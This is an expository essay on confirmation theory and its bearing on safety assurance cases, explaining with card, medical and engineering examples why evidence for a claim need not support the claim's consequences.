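# Evidence for a claim and for what the claim entails: why support does not always carry over, and what assurance should require of conjunctions

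## What does it mean for evidence to support a claim?

Confirmation theory is the part of philosophy that studies how evidence supports claims it does not prove. In one of its puzzles, someone draws a card from a deck and reports that it is an Ace. The report is evidence that the card is the Ace of Hearts, and the Ace of Hearts is red, but the report seems to be no evidence that the card is red.

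Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, raise the puzzle because they work on safety arguments, mostly for computer-based systems such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear plants. Reviewers of such an argument read a long series of claims, some supported by evidence and others by further claims. The card example suggests that good evidence for a claim may not support everything that follows from the claim. A reviewer could easily assume that it does, and could then approve a system because of a claim that nobody has given any reason to believe.

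More testing does not remove the need for these arguments. A critical failure in a commercial aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that, without other evidence, n hours of testing without a failure justify only about a 50% expectation of another n hours without one, so testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Assurance therefore also depends on prior confidence in the design, which must itself be supported by argument. Some AI developers now want such arguments too. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI proposed making structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a highly capable model for good results), but conceded that it could not yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

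### Entailment and conjunction

One claim entails another when the first cannot be true while the second is false. "The card is the King of Spades" entails "the card is a King". The reverse does not hold, because the card could be one of the other three Kings. Entailment depends only on the claims themselves, so it holds whether or not anyone has looked at the card.

A claim of the form "A and B" is a conjunction, and A and B are its conjuncts. A conjunction entails each of its conjuncts, so if "A and B" is true, both A and B must be true. A claim can be a conjunction without containing the word "and". "The card is the King of Spades" means the same as "the card is a King and the card is a spade", and an engineer who writes that a braking system works in all weathers has claimed that it works in rain, that it works in ice, and so on. A conjunction is false if any of its conjuncts is false,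 even if all the others are true.

### Probability before and after the evidence

The prior probability of a claim is how likely it is before considering the evidence, and the posterior probability is how likely it is afterwards. Suppose someone draws a card from a well-shuffled deck, and the claim is that it is a King. Four of the 52 cards are Kings, so the prior is 4/52, or 1/13. Someone then reports that the card is a face card (a Jack, Queen or King), which rules out forty cards. Four of the remaining twelve are Kings, so the posterior is 4/12, or 1/3.

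A posterior is a conditional probability. The usual notation is P(C | E), "the probability of C given E", with this definition:

P(C | E) = P(C and E) / P(E)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* (2015) suggests thinking of P(C | E), the probability of a claim C given evidence E, as the portion of the E-possibilities that are also C-possibilities. Suppose we draw a card at random from a standard 52-card deck, where C is that the card is a King and E is that it is a face card. Every King is a face card, so P(C and E) is 4/52, and P(E) is 12/52. Dividing the first by the second gives a P(C | E) of 4/12, or 1/3. Swapping C and E changes the result, because the probability of a face card given a King is 1.

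A claim is never more probable than anything it entails. Every card that makes "King of Spades" true also makes "King" true, so "King" must be at least as probable. It follows that a conjunction is never more probable than its least probable conjunct. Adding a conjunct to a claim usually lowers its probability. For example, "King" has a probability of 4/52, but "King of Spades" has a probability of only 1/52. The exception is a conjunct that is certain to be true if the rest is, so "a King and a face card" is exactly as probable as "a King". These rules hold for posteriors as well as priors, because updating on the evidence amounts to counting in a smaller deck.

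Nobody can count possibilities in this way for the claim that a reactor will shut down safely. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use subjective probabilities, which are numbers that express how confident someone is and must obey the same mathematical rules. An assessor may also give them roughly, as "low", "medium" or "high". Maher (2005), in *Confirmation Theory*, objects to equating the probability of a claim on some evidence with a person's degree of belief. He argues that if someone disputes that a theory is probable on the evidence, one has to respond by pointing to features of the evidence, not by proving that one firmly believes the theory. Whatever its merits as philosophy, this seems right as advice to a reviewer, because a developer's confidence figure is about as good as the reasons behind it.

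### Raising a probability and reaching a high one

"Support" can mean two things. Evidence gives a claim incremental support when it raises the claim's probability, so that P(C | E) is greater than P(C). It gives a claim threshold support when the claim's probability, given the evidence, is above a chosen level. Maher, who calls these incremental and absolute confirmation, leaves the level open but assumes that it is at least one half. (With a lower level, two claims that contradict each other could both pass.) The report of a face card gives "King" incremental support, since 1/3 is more than 1/13, but no threshold support. The report doesn't change the probability of "the card is a club", which stays at 1/4 because three of the twelve face cards are clubs.

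In one of Maher's examples, the gap is enormous. Someone will toss a fair coin 1,000 times, and the claim is that it will land heads every time. The prior probability is 1 in 2^1000. If the first toss lands heads, only 999 tosses remain, so the posterior is 1 in 2^999, twice the prior. The first head therefore gives the claim incremental support. But 1 in 2^999 is roughly 1 in 5 × 10^300, and nobody would say that the evidence had established the claim.

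Evidence can also lower a claim's probability and still leave it high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates this with a test for a rare disease, and the numbers below are from a similar example in Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). The disease affects 1% of people. The test detects every case but also comes out positive for 10% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the 10 who are ill test positive, and 99 of the 990 who are well also test positive. A person with a positive result therefore has a 10 in 109 chance of being ill, about 9%. The result has raised the probability of "ill" from 1% to 9% and lowered the probability of "well" from 99% to 91%. So "well" still has threshold support at a level of 90%, even though the evidence counts against it.

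When psychologists offer 90%, 10%, 50% and 89% as possible answers to the disease problem, most subjects don't choose 10%, which is correct, and the average answer is 85%. The usual explanation is that they forget how rare the disease is. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that the subjects are reporting how strongly the result supports the diagnosis, although they were asked how probable the diagnosis is. We can't tell from the average alone which explanation is right. Either way, the subjects give a high probability when the evidence has only raised a very low probability by a large amount, and I see no reason to expect safety reviewers to avoid the same mistake.

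A claim can have threshold support whether a test passes or fails, which is awkward for anyone who commissions tests. Suppose engineers are 99% confident that a component meets its specification, and they run a test that a good component passes 95% of the time and a bad one passes half the time. A pass raises their confidence to about 99.5%, and a failure lowers it to about 91%. If the threshold is 90%, the claim has threshold support either way. This cannot happen with incremental support, because if a result raises the probability of a claim, the absence of that result must lower it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly worry that a high posterior may be due almost entirely to a high prior, so they judge the weight of evidence by the change from prior to posterior.

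Evidence can give incremental support to several incompatible claims at once. When antibiotics fail to cure an infection, the failure makes bacteria a less probable cause and each of several viral diagnoses more probable, although the patient may have only one of them. Incremental support also depends on what one already knows. In another of Maher's examples, a coin lands heads on its first toss. This supports the claim that the coin has heads on both sides if one knows that its two sides are the same, but not if one knows that the coin is normal.

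Maher concludes that neither notion matches what people ordinarily mean when they say that evidence confirms a claim. Someone approving a safety-critical system presumably wants both a posterior high enough to act on and evidence that helped raise it to that level.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, resting on evidence, that a system has a critical property such as safety; a safety case is one about safety. At the top stands the claim that the developers want to establish. Below it are sub-claims, which serve as premises for the larger claim, and at the bottom is the evidence. Wherever possible, Bloomfield and Rushby want the conjunction of the sub-claims to entail the claim above it. This usually takes a side-claim as well, a condition that must hold for the step to be sound. They borrow a small example from a tutorial by Holloway, in which a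 teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game, and the father wants an argument that Tim is a safe driver. With some plausible evidence and a side-claim filled in, it looks like this:

```
TOP CLAIM: Tim is a safe driver
|
|-- Sub-claim 1: Tim meets all legal requirements for driving
|     Evidence: licensing record
|-- Sub-claim 2: Tim has not been in an accident
|     Evidence: insurer's file
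|-- Sub-claim 3: Tim has a reputation for driving safely
|     Evidence: reports from past passengers
|-- Sub-claim 4: Nothing in Tim's life is making him drive less safely
|     Evidence: a talk with Tim and his parents
|
|-- Side-claim: these four things together are enough for safe driving
```

The argument needs all four sub-claims. If Tim has had an accident, he may still be a safe driver, but this argument no longer establishes that he is. The argument needs the side-claim just as much, and Bloomfield and Rushby question whether the sub-claims cover the most important topics and whether they are sufficient. They would rather have specialists work out separately what makes young men safe drivers, and have the argument refer to that work.

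Evidence normally enters the argument in two stages. A measured claim states what the evidence is, and a useful claim states what it shows about the system. "The insurer's file lists no accidents" is a measured claim, and "Tim has not been in an accident" is the useful claim that the father cares about. For software, the measured claim might be that engineers ran a set of tests with a certain coverage of the code, and the useful claim might be that the code has no unreachable parts. Somebody has to justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one. The insurer's file, for example, could be missing an accident, since drivers do not report every one.

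A defeater is a doubt or new piece of information that would remove the justification for a claim or for a step in an argument. An accident that Tim never reported would be one. Support is indefeasible when it is so thorough that no credible new information would change the judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby set this standard for the argument as a whole. They use it to answer the puzzle about the cards by requiring that, when a claim resting on evidence is a conjunction, every conjunct has indefeasible support. To assert "Ace of Hearts", one needs such support for "Ace" and for "Hearts".

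## Why can evidence for "Ace of Hearts" leave "red" unsupported?

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the evidence is that a card is an Ace, the claim is that it is the Ace of Hearts, and the consequence is that it is red. Before the evidence, the card could be any of 52, of which one is the Ace of Hearts and 26 are red. The evidence leaves only the four Aces, of which one is the Ace of Hearts and two are red.

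| | Prior | Posterior, given an Ace |
|---|---|---|
| The card is the Ace of Hearts | 1/52 | 1/4 |
| The card is red | 26/52 = 1/2 | 2/4 = 1/2 |

The Ace of Hearts is now thirteen times as probable as before, while the probability of "red" has not changed. So the evidence incrementally supports the claim but not its consequence.

Any probability the evidence adds to "Ace of Hearts" also counts toward "red", because the Ace of Hearts is certain to be red. But the same evidence rules out most of the other red cards, which lowers the probability of "red" by the same amount, so it stays unchanged overall.

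### What "red" gains and what it loses

A red card is either the Ace of Hearts or one of the other 25 red cards. Before we learn anything about the card, these possibilities contribute 1/52 and 25/52 to the probability of "red". Learning that the card is an Ace raises the first contribution to 1/4, or 13/52. Of the other 25 red cards, only the Ace of Diamonds remains possible, so their contribution falls to 13/52. The gain and the loss are both 12/52, so the probability of "red" stays at 1/2.

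The same accounting works for any claim H that entails a consequence C. Either C is true along with H, or C is true without H, so with evidence E:

P(C) = P(H) + P(C and not-H)

P(C | E) = P(H | E) + P(C and not-H | E)

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that the change in C's probability is the sum of the changes for H and for "C and not-H". So the evidence supports C exactly when the probability of H rises by more than the probability of "C and not-H" falls.

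Yablo and Fitelson's *When Confirmation Transmits* states this as a theorem. The rise in C equals the rise in H minus the rise in "if C, then H". In the card example, "if the card is red, then it is the Ace of Hearts" is false only for the other 25 red cards, so its probability rises by 12/52 when theirs falls by 12/52. Kotzen had doubted that any interesting condition was both necessary and sufficient for support to carry over, and Yablo and Fitelson think they have found one. The theorem only rearranges the two sums above, but it suggests a useful question, which is whether the evidence supports the claim more than it supports the idea that the consequence is true only if the claim is.

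In the card example, learning that the card is an Ace leaves "red" at 50% because half of the Aces are red and so is half of the deck. If we remove the Ace of Clubs before drawing, 26 of the 51 remaining cards are red, as are two of the three Aces, so the same evidence raises "red" from 51% to 67%. If we remove the Ace of Diamonds instead, it lowers "red" from 49% to 33%. In both cases, it raises "Ace of Hearts" from 1/51 to 1/3. The amount by which evidence raises a claim's probability therefore doesn't determine whether it raises or lowers the probability of what the claim entails.

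This is why incremental support violates Hempel's special consequence condition, the principle that if evidence confirms a claim, it also confirms everything the claim entails. *How to Think About Indirect Confirmation* (2023) likewise concludes that when evidence confirms a theory, it is unsound to infer that the evidence also confirms a hypothesis the theory entails.

### Consequences that become less likely

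In Yablo and Fitelson's own card example, the evidence is that the card is black. This doubles the probability that it is the Ace of Spades, from 1/52 to 1/26. The Ace of Spades is an ace, but the probability that the card is an ace doesn't change, since 4/52 and 2/26 both equal 1/13.

The Ace of Spades also entails a slightly different consequence, "an ace or red", which does much worse. It is true of the 26 red cards and the two black Aces, so its prior is 28/52. Among the 26 black cards, only the two Aces make it true, so its posterior is 2/26. The evidence doubles the probability of the claim but cuts the probability of the consequence from 54% to 8%. In the accounting above, the consequence gains 1/52 through the Ace of Spades and loses 25/52 through the other cards.

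The same thing happens with more natural claims than "an ace or red". In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji adapt an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske in which Smith looks into a pen at the zoo and sees what appears to be a zebra. If the animal is a zebra, it is not a mule cleverly disguised as one. But a cleverly disguised mule would look just the same, so the animal's appearance is no evidence that it isn't a disguised mule.

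Suppose that before looking, Smith thinks there is a 90% chance that the animal is a zebra, a 1% chance that it is a disguised mule, and a 9% chance that it is something that looks nothing like a zebra. Looking rules out the third possibility. The probability of a zebra rises to 90/91, or 98.9%, and the probability of a disguised mule rises to 1/91, or 1.1%. The probability of "not a disguised mule" falls from 99% to 98.9%. Smith now has good evidence for "zebra" but slight evidence against "not a disguised mule", which "zebra" entails.

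Engineers face this problem whenever a fault would produce the same reading as a healthy system. Suppose a pressure gauge reads "normal", which is evidence that the pressure is normal. Normal pressure would rule out the combination of dangerously high pressure and a gauge stuck at "normal". But that combination was certain to produce this reading, so the reading makes it more likely than before. To rule it out, an engineer has to check something else, such as a second gauge.

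The changes in probability for a claim and its consequence can differ by much more than this. Yablo and Fitelson give a table in which the claim's probability rises by 49 percentage points and the consequence's falls by 49. We can read their table as a medical example with 57,600 people, of whom 576 have disease A, 512 have disease B, and nobody can have both. A test is positive for 450 of the people with A, 449 of the people with B, and one person with neither. A positive result raises the probability that a person has A from 1% to 50%, because 450 of the 900 people who test positive have it. "Has A" entails "does not have B", but the same result lowers the probability of "does not have B" from 99.1% to 50.1%.

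This case is nearly as extreme as possible. Suppose the claim's probability rises by x and the consequence's falls by x. The claim's posterior is then at least x, and the consequence's must be at least as high because the claim entails it. But the consequence's prior was at most 1, so its posterior is at most 1 − x. Therefore x can be at most one half.

### Unsupported, less likely and false

Bloomfield and Rushby make the puzzle sound more paradoxical than it is. They write that evidence can soundly support a claim that entails a second claim, "yet that second claim could be false". In their example, the card could turn out to be the Ace of Clubs, and they treat this possibility as refuting "red".

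A black card would make "red" false, but it would also make "Ace of Hearts" false, so no card could make the claim true and its consequence false. "Red" could still be false, but so could any claim with a probability below 1. Given an Ace, the probability of "red" is 1/2 and that of "Ace of Hearts" is 1/4, so "red" is less likely to be false. Someone who would bet on "Ace of Hearts" at given odds should be even happier to bet on "red" at the same odds.

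There are three different things that one might say about a consequence here:

- It is unsupported if the evidence does not raise its probability.
- The evidence makes it less likely if its probability falls.
- It is false if the world is not as it says, whatever the evidence was.

A consequence that becomes less likely is unsupported, but a consequence can also be unsupported without becoming less likely, as "red" is here. Neither support nor a change in probability settles whether a claim is true. If the card turns out to be the Ace of Hearts, "red" is true even though it was unsupported. If it turns out to be the Ace of Clubs, "Ace of Hearts" is false even though it had support. And if someone learns that a card is black and it turns out to be the Ace of Spades, "an ace or red" is true even though it became much less likely.

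The difference matters in practice because an unsupported safety claim needs evidence of its own, or a good reason for having believed it beforehand, while a false one needs a change to the system. Bloomfield and Rushby put the matter better a few lines later, where they say that the evidence provides no support for "red". Besides their rule that every conjunct needs indefeasible support, they suggest working out the probabilities of such "second-level" claims and judging the support for each claim at that level. This gives the right answer for "red". An Ace is as likely among the red cards (2 in 26) as among the black ones (2 in 26), so learning that the card is an Ace gives no evidence about its colour.

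### When the claim drags its consequence up

A reviewer cannot work through everything that a claim entails, so it helps to know when support is guaranteed to carry over. One condition follows from the rule that a consequence is never less probable than the claim. If the claim's posterior is higher than the consequence's prior, the consequence must have risen:

P(C | E) ≥ P(H | E) > P(C)

Roche and Shogenji call P(H | E) > P(C) the Dragging Condition, a name they take from Kotzen's *Dragging and Confirming* (2012). When the claim's probability rises above the initial probability of its consequence, it drags the consequence's probability up with it.

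Suppose we learn that a card is a King or an Ace. The probability of "King" rises from 1/13 to 1/2. Because "King" entails "face card", the probability of "face card" must now be at least 1/2, which is more than its prior of 3/13. In fact, it is exactly 1/2. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the probability of "Ace of Hearts" rises only to 1/4, which is below the prior of 1/2 for "red", so the same reasoning doesn't show that "red" became more probable.

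The condition also limits where the problem can arise. If evidence leaves a consequence unsupported, the consequence's prior was at least as high as the claim's posterior. Evidence that takes a claim to 95% can therefore fail to support only those consequences that were already at 95% or more. This is somewhat reassuring, because a claim that is now very probable can't have an improbable consequence. But all of the confidence in the unsupported consequence was there before the evidence. Before he looked at the animal, Smith was already 99% sure that it wasn't a disguised mule, and before she read the gauge, the engineer was already sure that it wasn't stuck. If nobody had a good reason for that earlier confidence, the new evidence has not provided one.

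Support can carry over even when the Dragging Condition fails. Roche and Shogenji discuss an example of Kotzen's in which a detective is 20% confident that the butler committed a crime and 90% confident that someone on the mansion staff did. New evidence raises the detective's confidence in the butler's guilt to 30%. That is far below 90%, so the condition fails, but the evidence may still support "someone on the staff did it." Whether it does depends on what the evidence would indicate if the butler were innocent.

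### When the evidence bears on the consequence only through the claim

Perhaps the evidence would then mean nothing. If the butler is innocent, his fingerprints on a glass may have no bearing on whether another member of staff is guilty. The claim about the butler is then said to "screen off" the evidence from the claim about the staff, which means that once we know whether the butler did it, the evidence makes no further difference to whether someone on the staff did. In symbols, H screens off E from C when:

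P(C | E and H) = P(C | H)

P(C | E and not-H) = P(C | not-H)

Shogenji (2003), in *A Condition for Transitivity in Probabilistic Support*, proved that if E supports H, H supports C, and H screens off E from C, then E supports C. We can also work out by how much. Splitting the possibilities according to whether H is true, and using the two equations above, gives:

P(C | E) = P(H | E) × P(C | H) + P(not-H | E) × P(C | not-H)

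P(C) = P(H) × P(C | H) + P(not-H) × P(C | not-H)

Whatever probability H gains, not-H loses. Subtracting the second line from the first therefore gives:

P(C | E) − P(C) = [P(H | E) − P(H)] × [P(C | H) − P(C | not-H)]

The first bracket is how much the evidence raises the probability of the claim, and the second is how much difference the claim makes to the probability of the consequence. If both are positive, so is the product. When H entails C, P(C | H) is 1, so the second bracket is positive unless C is certain even if H is false.

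For the butler, the first bracket is 0.3 − 0.2, or 0.1. The probability that someone on the staff did it if the butler didn't is 0.7/0.8, or 7/8. (Roche and Shogenji print 7/9, which seems to be a slip.) The second bracket is then 1/8, so the probability that someone on the staff did it rises by 0.1 × 1/8, or 0.0125, from 0.9 to 0.9125. The support carries over, but it is small because the detective already thought the culprit was probably on the staff.

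The formula gives a larger effect if we change the evidence in the card example. Suppose a witness looks at the card and says it is the Ace of Hearts. The witness names the right card 90% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 51 at random, so the probability of the Ace of Hearts given this report is 90%. If the witness is wrong, the report carries no information about the card's colour, so the claim screens off the evidence. The probability of the Ace of Hearts has risen by about 0.88, and the second bracket is 1 − 25/51, or about 0.51. The probability of "red" therefore rises by about 0.45, from 50% to about 95%.

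The witness's report and the fact that the card is an Ace both support "Ace of Hearts", which entails "red". But the witness's report is evidence about both the rank and the suit, whereas the fact that the card is an Ace is evidence only about the rank.

### How the Ace example breaks the condition

In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first of the two screening-off equations holds because the Ace of Hearts is red whatever else we learn. The second fails because learning that the card is an Ace lowers the probability of "red" even when we already know it is not the Ace of Hearts. With the Ace of Hearts ruled out, 25 of the remaining 51 cards are red, a probability of 49%. If we also know that the card is an Ace, only the Aces of Diamonds, Clubs and Spades are left, and the probability falls to 1/3.

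If the claim screened off the evidence from "red", the formula would raise the probability of "red" by 12/52 × 26/51 = 2/17, or about 12 percentage points. Because it doesn't, we add the evidence's effect on "red" when the card is not the Ace of Hearts, weighted by the posterior probability that it isn't. This correction is 3/4 × (1/3 − 25/51) = −2/17, which cancels the rise and leaves "red" at 1/2.

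The evidence need not be completely irrelevant once we know whether the claim is true. Roche (2012), in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*, showed that support still carries over if the equals signs in the two equations become "greater than or equal to". In other words, the evidence may have its own effect on the consequence as long as that effect isn't negative. When H entails C, only the second line needs checking, and it comes down to this:

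P(C | E and not-H) ≥ P(C | not-H)

A reviewer can apply this by asking whether the evidence would count against the consequence if the claim were false. If it wouldn't, then evidence that supports the claim also supports the consequence. In the gauge example it would, because if the pressure isn't normal but the gauge reads normal, a stuck gauge becomes a serious possibility.

Roche and Shogenji prefer this condition to the Dragging Condition because it is easier to check. It only requires judging which way the evidence points in a particular situation, whereas the Dragging Condition requires estimating the probabilities of two statements and comparing them. This seems an advantage in assurance, where probabilities can't be calculated as they can for a deck of cards and numerical estimates may be little better than guesses.

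If the answer to the reviewer's question is "yes", the reviewer needs to look at the consequence directly, because support may still carry over. Suppose the evidence is a report that a card is a King or an Ace, the claim is "King", and the consequence is "face card". If the card is not a King, it must be an Ace, so the evidence counts against "face card" when the claim is false. But the report still raises the probability of "face card" from 3/13 to 1/2, because it raises the probability of "King" from 1/13 to 1/2.

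### Longer chains of support

Screening-off also applies when H makes C more likely without entailing it. This is useful because many steps in real arguments fall short of entailment, and support can fail completely at those steps. In Roche's example, learning that a card is a Heart raises the probability of "red" from 1/2 to 1, and "red" raises the probability of "Diamond" from 1/4 to 1/2, but a Heart cannot be a Diamond. In a more everyday example from Roche and Shogenji, being an academic philosopher makes it more likely that someone has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more likely that someone is well paid, but it does not follow that academic philosophers are likely to be well paid.

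Even where screening-off holds, support usually weakens as it passes from a claim to its consequence. The second bracket in the formula is at most 1, so the consequence can't gain more than the claim did. Suppose some evidence raises the probability of a claim by 40 percentage points, and three further claims follow in a chain, each 50 points more probable if the one before it is true than if it is false. If every claim screens off what came before it, the three gains are 20, 10 and 5 points. Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, show that this weakening occurs on a wide class of measures, not just when support is measured by subtraction. In a safety argument with many layers, evidence at the bottom may therefore do very little to support a claim near the top, even if every step is a good one.

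Support that carries over may still be of little use to someone who doubts the consequence. G. E. Moore argued that since here is a hand, there is a material world. His evidence was his experience of seeing a hand, and Roche and Shogenji argue that this experience supports the existence of a material world. Without a material world, one would have the experience only in extraordinary circumstances, such as deception by an evil demon. In a material world with no hand nearby, one might have it because something else looked like a hand. So even if there is no hand, the experience isn't evidence against a material world, and the weaker screening-off condition holds.

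Many philosophers still find Moore's proof unconvincing. Roche and Shogenji suspect this is because the experience makes "here is a hand" probable enough to accept only for someone already confident that there is a material world. They concede that a simple version of this explanation isn't quite right, since evidence can make a claim probable overall without making it probable in every situation one has left open. The worry still matters for assurance. If engineers trust a test result only because they already believe the test equipment works, showing that the result supports the equipment's reliability will not persuade a reviewer who doubts the equipment.

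## Which kinds of support pass from a claim to its consequences?

The report that the card is an Ace supports "Ace of Hearts" but not "red", so incremental support violates the special consequence condition. The philosopher Carl Hempel, who proposed the condition in 1945, thought it nearly obvious, but he may have had another kind of support in mind. This matters for assurance because reviewers could accept a claim that is supported in one sense and then rely on its consequences as if they were supported in another.

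### Hempel's conditions

Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*, set out to define what it is for evidence to confirm a claim at all, leaving aside how strongly. In *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, published three months later, he listed conditions that any such definition should meet:

- **Entailment condition:** evidence confirms every claim that it entails. "This object is black" confirms "this object is black or grey".
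- **Consequence condition:** evidence that confirms each of several claims also confirms whatever those claims together entail.
- **Consistency condition:** unless the evidence contradicts itself, the claims it confirms never contradict it or one another.

The special consequence condition is the consequence condition for a single claim. Hempel's reason for it was that a consequence merely asserts "all or part of the combined content" of the claims it follows from. Someone who asserts "the card is the Ace of Hearts", for example, has already asserted that the card is red. But evidence for the whole need not be evidence for each part, because it may bear on only one of them. A report that the card is an Ace supports the claim that it is the Ace of Hearts, but bears only on the card's rank and not on its color.

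William Barrett had made this objection in 1941. Let C be "A and B". He argued that an observation that confirms A, and therefore C, may be irrelevant to B, although C entails B. Hempel replied in a footnote that Barrett was not justified in concluding that an observation that confirms A also confirms C. That step seemed to assume that evidence for a claim is also evidence for any stronger claim that entails it. Hempel called this assumption the converse consequence condition, and he had a proof that it leads to absurdity.

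### Any evidence for any claim

The converse condition has some appeal. Newton's law of gravitation entails Galileo's law of falling bodies (given some further assumptions), and physicists do regard experiments that confirm Galileo's law as confirming Newton's too. But if we add the converse condition to Hempel's others, any evidence confirms any claim. In his example, the evidence is that some object is a raven, and the claim is Hooke's law, which is about how springs stretch:

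1. "It is a raven" confirms itself, by the entailment condition.
2. It therefore confirms "it is a raven and Hooke's law holds", by the converse condition, because this conjunction entails "it is a raven".
3. It therefore confirms Hooke's law, by the special consequence condition.

Hempel blamed the second step, but a reader could just as well blame the third. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's logic of confirmation*, gives a shorter proof that doesn't use the special consequence condition. For any evidence E and any claim H, E entails "E or H" and therefore confirms it. H also entails "E or H", so by the converse condition E confirms H. Dropping the special consequence condition would therefore not save the converse condition.

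Hempel was right to reject the converse condition as a general rule, but this doesn't answer Barrett, who needed only one case in which evidence for A is also evidence for "A and B". Such cases are common with incremental support. Suppose that one bird in ten on a reserve is a raven, and that we are 90% confident of Hooke's law. Learning that a bird is a raven raises the probability of "it is a raven and Hooke's law holds" from 9% to 90%, but leaves the probability of Hooke's law at 90%.

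The same happens with any claim H that entails the evidence E. In that case "H and E" is the same as H, so the definition of conditional probability gives:

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E)

This is greater than P(H) as long as H was possible and E was not already certain. Evidence therefore gives incremental support to every uncertain claim that entails it, including the conjunction of the evidence with Hooke's law or with almost anything else. If incremental support also passed to consequences, a raven would support Hooke's law and nearly every other claim. The special consequence condition must therefore fail for incremental support, which we can see without a card example.

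### What Hempel may have meant

Rudolf Carnap, whose *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950) introduced much of the modern theory, thought that Hempel had confused incremental support with threshold support, which is a probability above some fixed level. As Huber reports the diagnosis, Hempel was thinking of incremental support when he proposed the entailment condition, then shifted to threshold support without noticing. Threshold support does pass to a claim's consequences, because they are never less probable than the claim.

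Carnap suspected the same shift behind the consistency condition. Hempel himself had observed that a finite set of measurements can fit several contradictory curves, and so seems to confirm all of them. Carnap considered this a clear refutation of the condition for incremental support. But with a threshold of at least one half, two contradictory claims can't both have threshold support, because their probabilities add up to no more than 1.

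Huber finds this reading uncharitable. Evidence that entails a claim gives it a probability of 1, so the entailment condition holds for threshold support too, and Hempel need not have shifted. On Huber's reading, Hempel had a single notion in mind, the plausibility of a claim given the evidence, but was also drawn to another, its informativeness. The weaker claim "the card is a King" leaves more possibilities open than "the card is the King of Spades", so it is more plausible but less informative. Plausibility passes from a claim to its consequences, while informativeness passes from a claim to whatever entails it. Hempel saw from his proof that he couldn't have both in one relation, and he kept plausibility.

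Hempel's reply to Barrett fits this reading. Barrett had conceded that the degree of confirmation of a consequence "cannot be less than" that of the claim. Hempel described the special consequence condition as the counterpart of this principle for confirmation without degrees. The principle holds for posterior probabilities but not for increases in probability.

Hempel's examples suggest otherwise. He held that observing a black raven confirms "all ravens are black", but one raven could hardly make that generalisation probable. At most, it makes it more probable than before. In *Open knowledge and changing the subject*, Yablo (2016) therefore proposes another reading, in which evidence confirms a claim only if it raises the probability of every part of the claim. Confirmation then passes to the parts of a claim almost by definition. The raven does not confirm "it is a raven and Hooke's law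 holds", because it does not make Hooke's law more probable. If Yablo is right, Hempel's notion was close to the rule that Bloomfield and Rushby propose for conjunctions, and it also needs an account of what counts as a part.

### What it costs to keep the condition

One can require the special consequence condition and define confirmation to satisfy it, as Hempel did. In his definition, evidence directly confirms a generalisation if it entails everything the generalisation implies about the objects mentioned in the evidence. The evidence also confirms whatever follows from the claims it directly confirms.

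The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an awkward result, based on an example by Nelson Goodman. Let "blite" mean "black if someone examines it by 2061, and white otherwise". A black raven that someone examines today is blite, so it directly confirms "all ravens are blite". That claim entails that any raven nobody examines by 2061 is white, so by Hempel's definition the black raven also confirms that those ravens are white. "All ravens are blite" is a conjunction of a claim about the ravens that people examine by 2061 and a claim about the rest. The observation is evidence only for the first conjunct, but under the special consequence condition it counts as support for the second too.

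Keeping the condition also limits what one can say about rival explanations. When antibiotics fail, for example, rival viral diagnoses become more probable. "Virus X alone caused this infection" entails that virus Y did not cause it, so under the condition, evidence for the first claim is also evidence for the second. If evidence for a claim is always evidence against its denial, the failure of the antibiotics could never support both diagnoses.

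Some philosophers have defended the condition because of its role in prediction. If evidence supports "all swans are white", it should presumably support "the next swan will be white", which the generalisation entails. This is often true, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a possible exception. Growth in a company's revenues last year is some evidence that revenues grew throughout its sector. But the company may have grown at the expense of a competitor, in which case its growth is evidence that the competitor's revenues did not grow.

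Suppose, for example, that the sector has two companies, A and B. Before seeing any accounts, an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that both grew, a 35% chance that only A did, a 35% chance that only B did, and a 10% chance that neither did. The analyst then learns that A grew, which had a probability of 55%. The probability that both grew rises from 20% to 20/55, or 36%, while the probability that B grew falls from 55% to the same 36%.

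Engineers could meet the same pattern when components share a load. If two pumps supply one pipe, a reading that pump A is within its limit supports "both pumps are within their limits". But pump A may be within its limit because pump B is carrying most of the load, so the reading can also be evidence that pump B is over its limit.

### High probability alone carries over

Threshold support has none of these difficulties, but it passes to consequences only because it requires a high probability, not an increase in probability. With a threshold of 80%, seeing the raven gives threshold support to "it is a raven and Hooke's law holds", and therefore to Hooke's law, which already had a probability of 90% before anyone saw the bird. Evidence can even give threshold support to a consequence that it counts against. When Smith sees what looks like a zebra, "not a disguised mule" becomes less probable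 but stays above the threshold.

Requiring evidence both to raise a claim's probability and to leave it high does not guarantee that support passes to the claim's consequences either. In Smith's case, the evidence meets both requirements for "zebra" but does not raise the probability of "not a disguised mule."

Huber reaches a similar combination from another direction. He calls a claim acceptable if, compared with its negation, it is at least as plausible given the evidence, at least as informative, and better on at least one of these two counts. In the simplest version of his theory, a claim's informativeness is the prior probability that it is false. A claim is then acceptable, roughly, if the evidence raises its probability from below one half to above it. A report from the witness who names the right card 90% of the time can make "Ace of Hearts" acceptable, but not "not the Two of Clubs",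 which was already almost certain and so had very little information to add.

| Relation between evidence and claim | Does it pass to what the claim entails? | Does it pass to claims that entail the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold support | Yes | No |
| Incremental support | No | No |
| Threshold and incremental support together | No | No |
| The claim entails the evidence | No | Yes |

### Accepting a claim and then deducing from it

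A reviewer of an assurance case has both to assign probabilities and, at some point, to accept a claim and reason from it. In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) proposes an interpretation of assurance cases that separates these two activities.

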